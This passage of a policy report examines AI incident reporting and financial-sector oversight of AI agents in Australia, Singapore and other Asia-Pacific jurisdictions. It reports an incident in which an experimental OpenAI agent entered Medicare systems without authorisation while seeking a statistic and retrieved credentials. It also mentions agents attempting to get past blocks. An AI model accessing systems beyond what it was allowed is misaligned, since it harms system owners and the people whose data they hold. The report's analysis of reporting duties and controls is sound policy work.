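It is harder to tell whether South Korean law would require OpenAI to report such an intrusion. OpenAI provides an online service there, and the statute requires such providers to report intrusions, without stating whose system the intruder must have entered. A report must include information such as the damage and the response, which suggests that the drafters meant intrusions into the provider's own system. The AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the ministry the results of their safety measures. It doesn't set a deadline for reporting a particular incident, and it may not cover a model that OpenAI doesn't provide to anyone.

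A Chinese developer whose agent entered a Chinese government site would be at greater legal risk than OpenAI, which doesn't offer its services in mainland China. The developer could face an investigation for the intrusion, but the four-hour reporting duty would probably fall on the agency that ran the site, and only if the incident was large enough.

### What the rapid review found

Albanese's government commissioned a "rapid review" in September, released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and published the text later. According to PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, OpenAI cooperated constructively once it had made contact, but the timing and method of its first disclosure were inadequate. OpenAI made that disclosure by emailing a public inbox, and it used AI to help write the email, according to a Guardian report cited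 in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

The review also criticises the government. Officials had designed and tested their procedures for malicious attacks, and were unsure whether an agent that broke in while looking for a statistic was something new. As a result, nobody considered the wider policy questions early on. The review recommends that technical agencies share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator. PM&C carried out the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, which had taken a day and a half to find the email, and this is a reason for some caution about the milder findings.

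Three of the recommendations matter most for reporting and liability:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with a time limit. It would cover "misaligned behaviour", which roughly means a model acting against its developer's intentions, as well as cyber incidents caused by agents.
- Recommendation 4 asks for ways to encourage timely reports, including reports of near misses. One option is to protect companies that disclose. Australia already limits how officials may use what companies volunteer about cyber incidents, so that regulators generally can't turn it against them.
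- Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to explore criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence of failing to prevent harm.

Other recommendations aim at closer relations with the developers. Officials might take secondments at AI companies, and the government would encourage the companies to do research and training in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. The Straits Times describes Australia as a key location for AI data centres because of its land and renewable energy, which gives the government some bargaining power.

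### The planned regulator and the possible offence

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, said it had begun to implement them and announced an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

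None of this is law as of early December 2026. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and it has accepted a recommendation to "consider" a duty, which doesn't commit it to a particular one. It hasn't said how many hours "rapidly" means or when that period would start. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asks where the government will find people who can test the models and investigate incidents.

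The failure-to-prevent offence, as Information Age describes it, would make a developer criminally liable if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors of computer crimes usually have to show that somebody knew the access was unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI knew about the access until August. The proposed offence is meant to avoid this problem. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

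It is unclear whether OpenAI would have committed the new offence. A prosecutor could argue that a company which gives an experimental model internet access and fewer safeguards hasn't taken reasonable steps. OpenAI could respond that the harm was minor and that it had no warning before June. Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident, although several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

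The offence as described covers companies that develop models, so it probably wouldn't apply to a bank that only uses one. Most of the planned duties don't seem to apply to such a bank either, but they could still help it if the model's developer had to disclose that a model had misbehaved elsewhere.

### Should developers have to report?

The main argument for a duty to report is that the developer may be the only one who knows about an intrusion. Services Australia learned of this one only from OpenAI's email, which its staff found 84 days after the event. By then, somebody with worse intentions could have found the same weakness. The Indian organisations in CERT-In's October alert hadn't noticed the agents in their systems either. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, since an admission can drive away customers and invite regulation. Britain is having the same debate.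 The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps to fill.

Developers already report voluntarily, which is one argument against requiring them to. OpenAI did eventually tell Australia, and Anthropic told the same parliamentary hearing that it had reviewed its own records and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. But a voluntary system lets each company choose what to look for, how long to take and whom to tell, and OpenAI chose badly on the last two.

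A more serious worry is that a duty to report could discourage developers from searching for incidents. OpenAI found this one because it decided to search its old runs. If the deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, and late reports are penalised, a company that never searches is safer than one that does. Australia could address this by also requiring developers to monitor their agents, and by protecting those who disclose promptly, as recommendation 4 suggests. The threat of prosecution under recommendation 8 would discourage disclosure, so the government will have to decide which disclosures it protects before it can expect companies to be open.

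Developers have already found many similar incidents, and reviewing agents' activity costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. If every failed attempt to get past a block counted as misaligned behaviour, the regulator would receive far more reports than it could read. A workable law could require a quick report when an agent enters someone else's system, and a periodic summary of failed attempts and of misbehaviour that stayed inside a test environment.

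The Medicare case is poor support for any claim by developers that they need time to get the facts right. OpenAI spent four weeks checking before it sent the email, and still reported no evidence of access to credentials. It later said the model had retrieved them. A two-line warning in August, followed by corrections, would have been more useful to Services Australia.

A duty limited to confirmed intrusions therefore seems justified, but its effect would depend on its terms. If developers had to report within 72 hours of becoming aware of an intrusion, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email. The duty would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the intrusion unless the law also required monitoring. The government was responsible for the nine days the news took to reach the Prime Minister's office, and it could shorten that delay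 now by giving developers a contact who answers at night.

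## Extra rules for banks and insurers

The bank that uses the refund agent already has a supervisor in each city where it operates, and these supervisors can demand detailed controls on the agent without an AI law. Australia's planned AI regulator would supervise the companies that develop AI models.

### Why a supervisor needs no AI law

A bank needs a licence to operate, unlike a furniture shop, which can start using an AI agent without asking anyone. The authority that grants the licence can attach conditions, demand documents, send inspectors and order changes. It can usually also write standards that bind every firm it licenses. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, sets such standards under banking and insurance statutes. A standard on access to a bank's systems applies to an AI agent once the agent has a login.

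Two cases from 2023 show what a supervisor can do to a firm with weak technology, although neither involved AI. APRA made the health insurer Medibank hold an extra A$250 million of capital after criminals stole its customers' data. In Singapore, MAS raised the extra capital that DBS, the country's largest bank, had to hold to about S$1.6 billion after its digital services failed repeatedly. MAS later barred DBS from making non-essential IT changes for six months. A bank under such a ban probably couldn't launch a refund agent.

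The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which oversees how financial firms treat customers, also relies on general duties. In 2022 it persuaded the Federal Court that RI Advice, a financial advice company, had breached its licence duties by managing cyber risk poorly, although no statute specified what security the company needed.

The drawback of general duties is that they don't give banks specific limits. No standard sets the largest refund an agent may make without human approval, for example, so a bank has to judge what an inspector would accept. It may find out whether it judged correctly only after something goes wrong.

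### Australia's standards and an agent from a vendor

#### Information security: CPS 234

Prudential Standard CPS 234 makes a bank's board ultimately responsible for information security. The bank must classify its data and systems by how critical and sensitive they are, protect them accordingly and test the protection. These duties still apply when a vendor manages the data or systems, and the bank must also assess the vendor's security.

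For the refund agent, the bank would classify the card records, the refund tool and the agent's credentials, along with the prompts if the vendor stores them. Skilled testers who are independent of the people running the controls must then try to bypass those controls. How often they test depends partly on how often the system changes, so one test a year would be hard to justify if the vendor updates the model every month.

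CPS 234 also requires banks to report some weaknesses before any harm occurs. For example, if testers find that the agent can open every mortgage file and the vendor needs six months to fix this, the bank has 10 business days to tell APRA, provided the weakness is material. The general privacy and cybersecurity laws of the seven jurisdictions mostly require reports only after an incident.

#### Operational risk: CPS 230

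CPS 230, in force since July 2025, requires banks and insurers to identify their critical operations, decide how much disruption to each they could tolerate, and plan to stay within those limits. The standard's list of critical operations includes payments and customer enquiries for banks, and claims processing for insurers.

The refund agent is involved in both of the bank's listed operations, but its vendor counts as a "material service provider" only if the bank relies on the vendor for a critical operation or the vendor exposes the bank to material operational risk. A bank that can easily go back to handling refunds by hand may conclude that it doesn't rely on the vendor. An insurer whose agent assesses most claims would find that much harder to argue.

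If the vendor is material, the bank must investigate it before signing. The contract must give the bank and APRA access to information, make the vendor liable for its subcontractors' failures and allow the bank to terminate it. The bank must put the vendor on a register that it sends to APRA every year. It must also notify APRA before it enters a material arrangement that moves the service offshore, such as one where the model runs in the United States.

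Amendments that took effect in July 2026 exempt some unusual providers from parts of the contract rules. Financial Standard's *APRA sharpens oversight, flags tech and geopolitical risks* gives government agencies and payment system operators as examples. An ordinary AI vendor is unlikely to qualify.

The company that trained the model may be a "fourth party", a supplier to the bank's supplier. The bank probably has no contract with that company, but CPS 230 still requires the bank to have a policy for managing the risks from fourth parties that its critical operations rely on. In practice, the bank has to get its vendor to pass on warnings about updates and defects.

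The bank also needs staff who can take over. If an employee takes six minutes to settle a complaint by hand, 400 complaints take 40 hours, or a full day's work for five people. A plan to "revert to manual processing" isn't credible if the bank has moved those five people to other jobs.

### What Australian supervisors found in 2026

In late 2025, APRA examined how a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, which manage pension savings, were using AI. It published the findings in a letter to industry on 30 April 2026. In *APRA's AI letter*, Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) describe the letter as APRA's first published expectations on AI for boards and accountable executives.

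All the firms were adopting AI, and they were moving from internal tools to uses such as sorting insurance claims and processing loan applications. APRA (2026) found that their controls had not kept up:

- Systems for managing identity and access had not adjusted to AI agents.
- Some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace a critical one.
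- Few contracts had specific terms on audit rights, model updates or incident notices.
- Many firms had a policy against unapproved AI tools but no technical means of blocking them.
- Firms tested samples at one point in time, although models can change or get worse after a test.
- Boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries.

APRA didn't publish the number of firms or say how many had each weakness, so we can't tell how common the problems are. The findings are still worrying because these firms are among those with the most money and staff to spend on controls. An older ASIC review, from 2024, covered 624 uses of AI at 23 licensed firms and found that nearly half the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers.

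In the letter, APRA asks firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, name an owner for each stage of a system's life, and involve people in high-risk decisions. It also asks for controls on what agents do, continuous monitoring, and a fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. The letter is guidance, but APRA can take enforcement action under the binding standards and says it will consider doing so against firms that manage AI risks poorly.

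ASIC followed with its own open letter on 8 May, which echoed APRA's view, according to Sparke Helmore's *APRA's call to action on AI governance*. ASIC and APRA's *Resilience at frontier AI speed* records that when the two regulators met with industry, participants spoke of a growing need to back up awareness with evidence of practical testing. So for the bank, a test report showing that the payment system rejected an oversized refund is worth more than a policy that forbids one.

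APRA's concern about AI grew during the year. In November its chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of its three concerns about AI had escalated (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*). APRA reported in its outlook that month that 80 of the top 100 service providers were offshore (Recamara, 2026, *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*). Almost 50 of the top offshore suppliers are in the United States, and APRA has called a Microsoft outage a "near miss" for the financial system (Bolivar, 2026, *APRA calls Microsoft outage a "near miss" for financial system*).

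APRA will also model disruption caused by AI for the first time in its 2027 stress test, which estimates how financial firms would cope with an imagined crisis. One bank can replace a faulty refund agent, but if ten banks use the same model, they may all need a replacement on the same day, a problem no single bank's contract can solve. Britain has given its financial regulators direct powers over suppliers that the government designates as critical, whereas APRA's standards reach suppliers mainly through the firms it supervises.

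### Singapore's guidelines on AI risk

MAS has finalised the guidelines on AI risk management that it proposed in November 2025. The draft proposed a 12-month transition, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), but the final version takes effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028. Ignoring MAS guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect how MAS rates a firm's risks and how closely MAS supervises the firm.

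Xinhua reports that, under the final guidelines, firms should set clear accountability at the top, manage risks throughout an AI system's life, control third-party AI, and match their effort to the risk. The draft shows what this could involve. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law-firm note on the draft, lists an accurate, up-to-date inventory of AI uses, systems and models, and a rating of each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it.

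The refund agent can refund at most S$50 without approval, but at 400 refunds a day it could wrongly pay out up to S$20,000 daily. It also reads personal data, which adds to its potential impact. It is fairly complex because it plans its own steps. The bank relies on it heavily for small refunds, which nobody checks beforehand, and less for large ones. A medium rating seems reasonable. If the bank raised the limit to S$500, the possible loss would grow tenfold and the bank would need to review the rating, even if the model hadn't changed.

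The rating then determines how much testing the agent needs. MAS reviewed AI at key banks in 2024 and published a paper on the good practices it saw. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* lists among them independent validation or peer review before launch, depending on the risk, and monitoring afterwards. MAS's paper focuses on good practices, so it covers less of what banks do badly than APRA's letter does.

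The guidelines cover agents but leave room for more guidance on them. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes a toolkit that also covers agents. The toolkit is not binding, but a consortium of 24 firms helped write it, so it reflects what the industry finds workable.

MAS is working separately on agents that belong to customers. Goh (2026) reports in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that MAS chief Chia Der Jiun warned people in November not to give AI agents their financial account login details, because safeguards were still too weak. MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank check an agent's identity, authority and mandate, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. A customer's agent could then ask for a refund without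 pretending to be the customer. The protocol wouldn't cover what the bank's own agent may do in reply.

Older MAS notices already require the bank to protect customer information from unauthorised access, secure its administrator accounts and limit the downtime of critical systems. The bank therefore can't leave its refund agent unprotected until 2027.

### The other five jurisdictions

Hong Kong's guidance is the most specific about customers. In an August 2024 circular, the Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human involved in the early stage of using customer-facing generative AI. It also asked them to let customers opt out or request human intervention where practicable. This guidance covers a refund agent that talks to customers, so the bank needs an employee who can take over. The securities regulator's November 2024 circular treats AI-generated investment advice as high-risk and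 expects a person to check it.

India combines a voluntary framework for banks with a binding rule for securities firms. A committee set up by the Reserve Bank published a framework for responsible AI in August 2025. In one survey it used, about 21 percent of 612 supervised firms were using or developing AI. The committee recommended a board-approved AI policy and an inventory, and suggested leniency towards a first mistake by a firm with proper safeguards. Its report is not binding, but the Reserve Bank's outsourcing rules are, and under them a bank remains responsible for what its IT vendors do. The securities regulator, SEBI, went further in February 2025 by making the firms it regulates responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, whether they built it or bought it.

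Japan's Financial Services Agency has mostly tried to encourage AI use. Its March 2025 discussion paper warns firms that they risk falling behind if they avoid AI, and relies largely on existing rules. The agency can still inspect banks and order improvements, so a Tokyo branch with a poorly controlled refund agent could face such an order even if no AI rule applied.

In South Korea, an older security rule may affect a bank more than the AI Basic Act does. The rule has required financial firms to separate their internal systems from the internet, which made it hard to use a model hosted on its developer's servers. Since 2024, the financial regulator has allowed exemptions for generative AI, subject to security conditions. A Seoul branch may therefore need permission before its agent sends any prompts, which is a stronger control than anything the AI Basic Act requires for refunds.

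China's data security measures for banks and insurers are binding and mention AI directly. They require firms to manage AI models centrally, explain how data affects the results and prepare an alternative in case they have to stop using the AI. The Shanghai branch therefore needs a fallback much like the one APRA expects in Sydney. Separate outsourcing rules prohibit a bank from handing responsibility for its IT management or cybersecurity to a vendor.

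### Executives who have to answer

Rules on individual accountability change who is willing to approve an agent. The last column is an estimate of who would sign the approval, since none of these rules specifies who must sign for AI agents.

| Jurisdiction | Rule on individuals | Likely signatory for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Financial Accountability Regime: binding for banks since March 2024 and insurers since March 2025 | The accountable executives for card operations and technology |
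| China | Data security measures: binding; the head of the bank has primary responsibility for data security | The senior manager in charge of data security, with the business head |
| Hong Kong | Approval of bank chief executives and directors: binding; securities firms also name managers in charge of core functions | The senior manager for the business |
| India | Reserve Bank approval of bank chief executives: binding; no general map of executives' duties | The business head, after review by IT and security |
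| Japan | Directors' general duties: binding; no separate regime for senior managers | The business head, under the bank's own rules |
| Singapore | Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct: guidance, September 2021 | The senior manager responsible for the business |
| South Korea | Map of executives' responsibilities: binding for banks since January 2025 | The executive whose mapped duties include refunds |

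Australia's regime has the clearest financial consequences for executives. An accountable executive must take reasonable steps to prevent serious failures in their area. The bank generally has to defer at least 40 percent of the executive's variable pay for four years and reduce that pay if the executive breaches these duties. APRA and ASIC can also seek to bar people from such jobs. Executives who face these penalties are unlikely to rely on a product manager's assurance that an AI agent works.

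South Korea's map ties each executive to specific internal controls, and the regulator can reduce a sanction if the executive took considerable care. Both regimes therefore give executives a reason to document their care. That can improve controls, but it can also produce paperwork that protects the executive without making the agent safer. An executive's sign-off is most useful when that executive can also stop the agent or lower its refund limit.

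Agents make it harder to divide this responsibility. For example, the head of card operations may decide which refunds to automate, while the technology chief controls the agent's access and the risk chief checks both. If a fraudster tricks the agent, each executive can blame another. Under Australian law, executives who share a responsibility are jointly accountable for it, but the bank still has to decide who may switch the agent off at night.

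### Approving the refund agent in Sydney and Singapore

Suppose the bank buys the agent from a vendor, the model runs in the United States, and refunds above 50 local dollars need an employee's approval. Neither APRA nor MAS normally approves individual software products, but either can later ask the bank why it thought the agent was safe.

In Sydney, the head of card disputes proposes the agent, and the bank first decides whether the agent would support a critical operation. The security team gives the agent its own identity and tests it with fraudulent emails. Procurement negotiates notice of model updates, audit rights and exit terms, and notifies APRA before signing the contract if the offshore arrangement is material. Staff practise handling refunds by hand. The risk team challenges the results, and the accountable executives then sign off. The board approves the policy on service providers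 and the limits on disruption, but it needn't vote on each agent. For a foreign bank's branch, a senior officer outside Australia takes on the board's duties.

In Singapore, the bank would start by entering the agent in its AI inventory and rating its risk, which determines how much independent validation the agent needs. The bank would then check the agent against the binding technology notices and any outsourcing rules that apply. The senior manager responsible for card disputes signs off, and a committee from several departments may review the decision if the bank's AI risks are material.

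| Evidence | APRA in Sydney | MAS in Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record of the agent | Entry in an inventory of AI tools and uses | Inventory entry, from October 2027 |
| Risk assessment | Effect on critical operations and on data security | Rating by impact, complexity and reliance, as in the draft |
| Access | Proof that the agent opens only what it needs | Proof that customer data is protected, under existing notices |
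| Testing | Independent security tests, repeated as the agent changes | Validation in proportion to risk, with life-cycle controls due by October 2028 |
| Vendor | Assessment, contract terms, map of suppliers and exit plan | Assessment of third-party AI and contingency plans |
| Failure | Results of a drill without the agent | Recovery plan, with strict limits if the system is critical |
| Human role | Named people for high-risk decisions | Oversight matched to the rating |
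| Accountability | Accountable executives' reasonable steps | Senior manager's responsibility, under guidance |

The bank can use most of this evidence for both MAS and APRA, including the test with a fraudulent email and a log showing that the payment system rejected a $51 refund. It would add a risk rating for MAS and, for APRA, a closer study of its suppliers and how it would cope without them.

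The largest difference at the end of 2026 is timing. A bank launching the agent in Sydney would already have to comply with CPS 234 and CPS 230 and satisfy its accountable executives. In Singapore, it would have to meet the older technology notices immediately but would have until October 2028 to meet the new expectations on testing and monitoring AI. A cautious bank would do that work before launch, because testing an agent before it pays out money costs less than reconstructing two years of refunds for an inspector.

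## Whether companies oversee agents differently from country to country

A bank that can show APRA and MAS mostly the same evidence has little reason to run its agent differently in Sydney and Singapore. It is harder to find out whether companies do run their agents the same way in different countries, because most public evidence covers what developers publish and vendors offer, and much less covers the settings companies use.

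### Three predictions

Companies could respond to different national rules in three ways:

- They build once to the strictest rule. The bank would find the toughest requirement in any of its cities and apply it in all of them. Identical settings would support this prediction, but only if they matched the strictest law and changed everywhere when one country tightened its rules.
- They configure agents country by country. Settings would differ between cities in the direction that local law suggests, and a new Indian rule would change only Mumbai's.
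- They change documents while agents run the same everywhere. Each branch would have its own privacy notice and risk assessment, but the agent's permissions, approval points and logs would be identical. A new law would lead to a new policy and no change in the software.

Iradukunda's argument about the cost of separate versions supports building one version for every country, and Christoph's argument about cheap paperwork supports changing only the documents. One company could easily do both, and also build some controls differently for particular countries. The bank might keep logs everywhere for the longest required period, process Shanghai's data locally, and rewrite its privacy policy to meet Australia's disclosure duty. Testing the predictions for each control therefore makes more sense than testing them for each company.

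Identical settings can also have different causes. If every branch requires approval for refunds above $50, the reason could be a strict law, a vendor's default or one cautious manager. To tell these apart, a researcher has to know how the setting came about.

### What developers publish about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, compared 30 prominent general-purpose agents selected from 95 candidates. For each agent, they used public information available by 31 December 2025 to fill in 45 fields on subjects such as approval requirements, monitoring and safety tests. They didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

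Five of the 30 agents came from developers incorporated in China. Only one of these, from Z.ai, had a published safety framework, compared with half of all 30. It was also the only one of the five with documented compliance standards, such as security certifications.

This is weak evidence that Chinese agents get less oversight. The share covers only five agents, so one more published framework would double it from 20 to 40 percent. Staufer and colleagues note that the Chinese developers may comply with standards without documenting it publicly, and some may have given their regulator documents that they never published. The data is also almost a year old.

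A bigger problem for this comparison is that the index covers developers' public documents, not deployers' practice. Thirteen of the 30 agents are business products, whose developers generally leave it to customers to tell people they are dealing with AI, and often to set up safeguards too. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires human approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents triggered automatically by a change in the data can run without it. Two companies could oversee Breeze very differently, and its index entry would be the same.

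The index also can't show how most of the region's laws affect developers, because none of its 30 agents comes from a company incorporated in Australia, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Singapore or South Korea. Of the 30, 21 come from American companies, five from Chinese ones and the rest from companies incorporated in Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands. Incorporation is a rough guide to where a company comes from. Manus counts as a Cayman Islands company, although its founders started it in China and later moved it to Singapore.

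Some gaps recorded in the index occur in agents from different countries. Four agents, from Alibaba (China), HubSpot (US), IBM (US) and n8n (Germany), had no documented way for a user to stop them. Approval requirements varied more by type of product than by country. Some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents ask only before risky steps such as payments.

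### What Singapore's case studies show

The May 2026 version of IMDA's framework has 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, which come closer to deployers' practice.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking. It needs an engineer's approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. It also needs approval to run commands, but the engineer can give this permanently for a project or a particular command. If monitoring software later finds a command suspicious, the engineer has to approve it despite the earlier permission. A user or organisation can loosen these defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project that involves passwords or live systems. Tencent says the design reflects the risk of each action and the need to avoid alert fatigue, the tendency to stop reading warnings when there are too many.

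GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. At first, only its own employees could use them, and only on lower-risk systems. The agents also couldn't connect to other tools through MCP. Meanwhile, GovTech began building central logging and a safer way to connect approved tools, and had testers attack its safeguards. By May 2026 it was starting to extend access to developers in other agencies, and planned to include vendors and contractors later. It wanted to limit the damage from early mistakes without making the agents so awkward to use that developers avoided them.

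Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include changes to security settings.

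None of the 14 case studies traces a control to a named law. The closest is PwC Singapore's, in which a risk team advises on controls and considers "any regulatory requirements", but the case study doesn't name any. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, limits its payroll agent with a digital credential that includes government-mandated contribution rates. Those rates determine what employees receive but don't require anyone to supervise the agent. In tests by Google and Singaporean agencies, an agent filling in applications for social assistance often included personal details it should have left out. Privacy law has a similar principle about leaving out such details, but the case study treats the error as a performance problem.

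Laws may have shaped these controls even though the companies give no legal reasons for them. Singapore has no AI statute for companies to cite, as Mondaq notes. IMDA had also asked for examples that illustrated its framework, so companies described their controls in the framework's terms. Other laws can still be the reason for a process. The private bank owned by OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, uses agents to draft memos on the source of customers' wealth, which employees then check. Banks investigate the wealth of higher-risk customers partly because anti-money-laundering rules require it, but the case study doesn't mention those rules.

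Two other cases bear more directly on the predictions. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels by how much they can do and how closely people supervise them. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, while those at higher levels need an impact assessment or a technical review. MSD describes one system for the whole company and mentions no national versions. Stability Solutions, which operates in the United States and Singapore, gives less data to an agent that talks to outsiders than to its internal agents, and employees check outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. Both companies vary their controls according to the agent's power and exposure. This is only weak evidence against country-by-country configuration, because neither company set out to describe national differences.

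Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* suggests that businesses tailor these practices to their own regulatory environments. This is a law firm's advice, not a finding that companies do so. The firm's head of technology law also contributed to the framework update.

### Vendors' regional settings

Vendors' products differ between countries, mostly in where they process data. Microsoft announced that by the end of 2025, customers in Australia, India and Japan could have their prompts and answers from Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, processed in their own country. Malaysia was due to follow in 2026. The announcement covered 15 countries, but not Singapore, South Korea, Hong Kong or China.

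Microsoft aims the option particularly at governments and highly regulated industries, so law probably contributes to the demand. But the list of countries doesn't match the strictness of their laws. It includes Australia, where a bank can usually send data abroad under a suitable contract, but not South Korea, which has stricter transfer rules. Market size and existing data centres may explain the choice better. Customers in South Korea can get extra commitments from Microsoft on local data storage, but data stored in one country can still go to another for processing.

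According to Microsoft's *Turn on copilots and generative AI features*, from about 2024, Microsoft processed AI prompts from its business app platform locally for customers in Australia and India. For customers in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, it processed them in the United States, once an administrator had agreed. According to a later Microsoft page, if the administrator refuses, no data leaves the region but some features may stop working. Two companies with identical policies, one in Sydney and one in Singapore, could therefore have had different AI features because of where Microsoft processed their prompts.

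Default settings can also make companies look alike. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would turn on models from the American developer Anthropic by default in Copilot for many customers. It leaves them off by default in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the four European Free Trade Association countries. *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) suggests this is probably because Anthropic processes the data in the United States. According to *Reminder* (Asböck, 2026), the models should be on by default for all other commercial customers. Companies in Sydney, Mumbai and Singapore would then start with the same setting under three different privacy laws. If their administrators never changed it, a researcher could mistake the shared setting for a deliberate regional policy.

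This default could also undermine a company's choice to process data locally for legal reasons. Microsoft's offer of local processing covers models hosted on its Azure OpenAI service. A Sydney bank that relied on that offer but left Anthropic's models on might have some prompts processed outside Australia.

Microsoft says it has since introduced a separate setting for Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint, and that the setting is on by default for European customers that joined after 25 March 2026. A vendor can thus change how companies use AI at a time unrelated to any new law.

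Log retention would be more informative than data location, because customers often choose how long to keep logs. A cloud vendor could count how many customers in each country keep their agents' logs for each length of time. If many Indian customers chose exactly 180 days and hardly any Australian ones did, this would be strong evidence that companies adjust the setting by country. If customers in both countries mostly kept the vendor's default, India's 180-day rule would seem to have had little effect.

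### What enforcement and surveys can add

After South Korea's privacy regulator investigated DeepSeek in 2025, the company changed its product for Korean users. It gave them privacy terms that referred to Korean law and a setting to refuse some transfers of their data abroad. But the case concerned a chatbot's data transfers, so we can't infer from it whether a regulator could get a company to add human approvals to an agent in one country.

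Most fines for data breaches are less useful for judging whether companies' controls differ by country. Singapore's fine against Air Sino-Euro, for instance, shows what happens to a company with weak security, but not whether that company protected data better in other countries.

Surveys could compare many companies at once, but they often come from firms with something to sell. iTnews Asia's *Can APAC enterprises afford to wait for governments to shape AI governance?* repeats a SailPoint finding that 82 percent of organisations deploying AI agents lack clear accountability for them. The article's author is a vice president at SailPoint, which sells software for managing identities and access. The article doesn't give the sample size, the wording of the question or results by country. The figure is weak evidence about the region and can't help compare countries within it.

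A McKinsey survey that Staufer and colleagues cite has a clearer sample. Of 1,993 companies surveyed in June and July 2025, 62 percent said they were at least experimenting with agents. However, McKinsey sells advice on AI, and the figure doesn't measure how well companies supervise their agents. The Reserve Bank of India has less of a commercial motive, but its survey of 612 firms it supervises covers only one country.

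Even a large, honest survey can include too few companies in each jurisdiction to compare them reliably. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen companies respond, about 143 in each of the seven jurisdictions, and around 80 percent in each say that somebody is responsible for every agent. Two jurisdictions would have to differ by more than about nine percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. Companies that answer such surveys are rarely a random sample, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

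### Other reasons for difference and sameness

International standards may make companies more alike even where local laws differ. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI, including how it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its performance. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. The standard doesn't specify how much an agent may refund or how long its logs must be kept, so certified branches in two countries could have nearly identical procedures but quite different controls on their agents. That would be the opposite of the prediction that only documents change from country to country.

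Shared suppliers have a similar effect. Apart from those made by Chinese developers with their own models, almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If a company set a lower refund limit in Shanghai because its agent there used a less familiar model, that would be an indirect effect of China's transfer rules, since no Chinese rule mentions refund limits.

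Company size also affects oversight. A large bank can employ people to adjust an agent for each city, while a furniture shop with branches in two countries will probably accept the vendor's defaults in both. A survey that covered mostly banks in Singapore and mostly shops in India would find large differences in oversight even if the two countries had identical laws. Financial supervisors also push banks in different countries towards similar controls.

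Labour costs can cause differences between countries that appear to come from the law. Human approval costs less where wages are lower, so the bank might have employees check more refunds in Mumbai than in Sydney even under the same rules. Companies may also put off complying with a strict law if they don't expect anyone to enforce it. For example, the Data Protection Board, which is meant to enforce India's new privacy law, still had no members in mid-November 2026.

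The evidence so far that companies configure agents differently by country is strongest for data location, where vendors already sell regional options and some laws restrict data exports. For decisions about when an agent needs approval, companies mostly describe rules based on risk, which they could apply in every country. This doesn't show that they design for the strictest law, since a company can use the same approvals everywhere without consulting any country's law.

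### A study that could isolate the effect of law

A better test would compare the same companies' settings before and after a rule takes effect. India's one-year retention rule for logs and personal data, which starts in May 2027, is a good candidate because researchers can measure changes in how long companies keep them.

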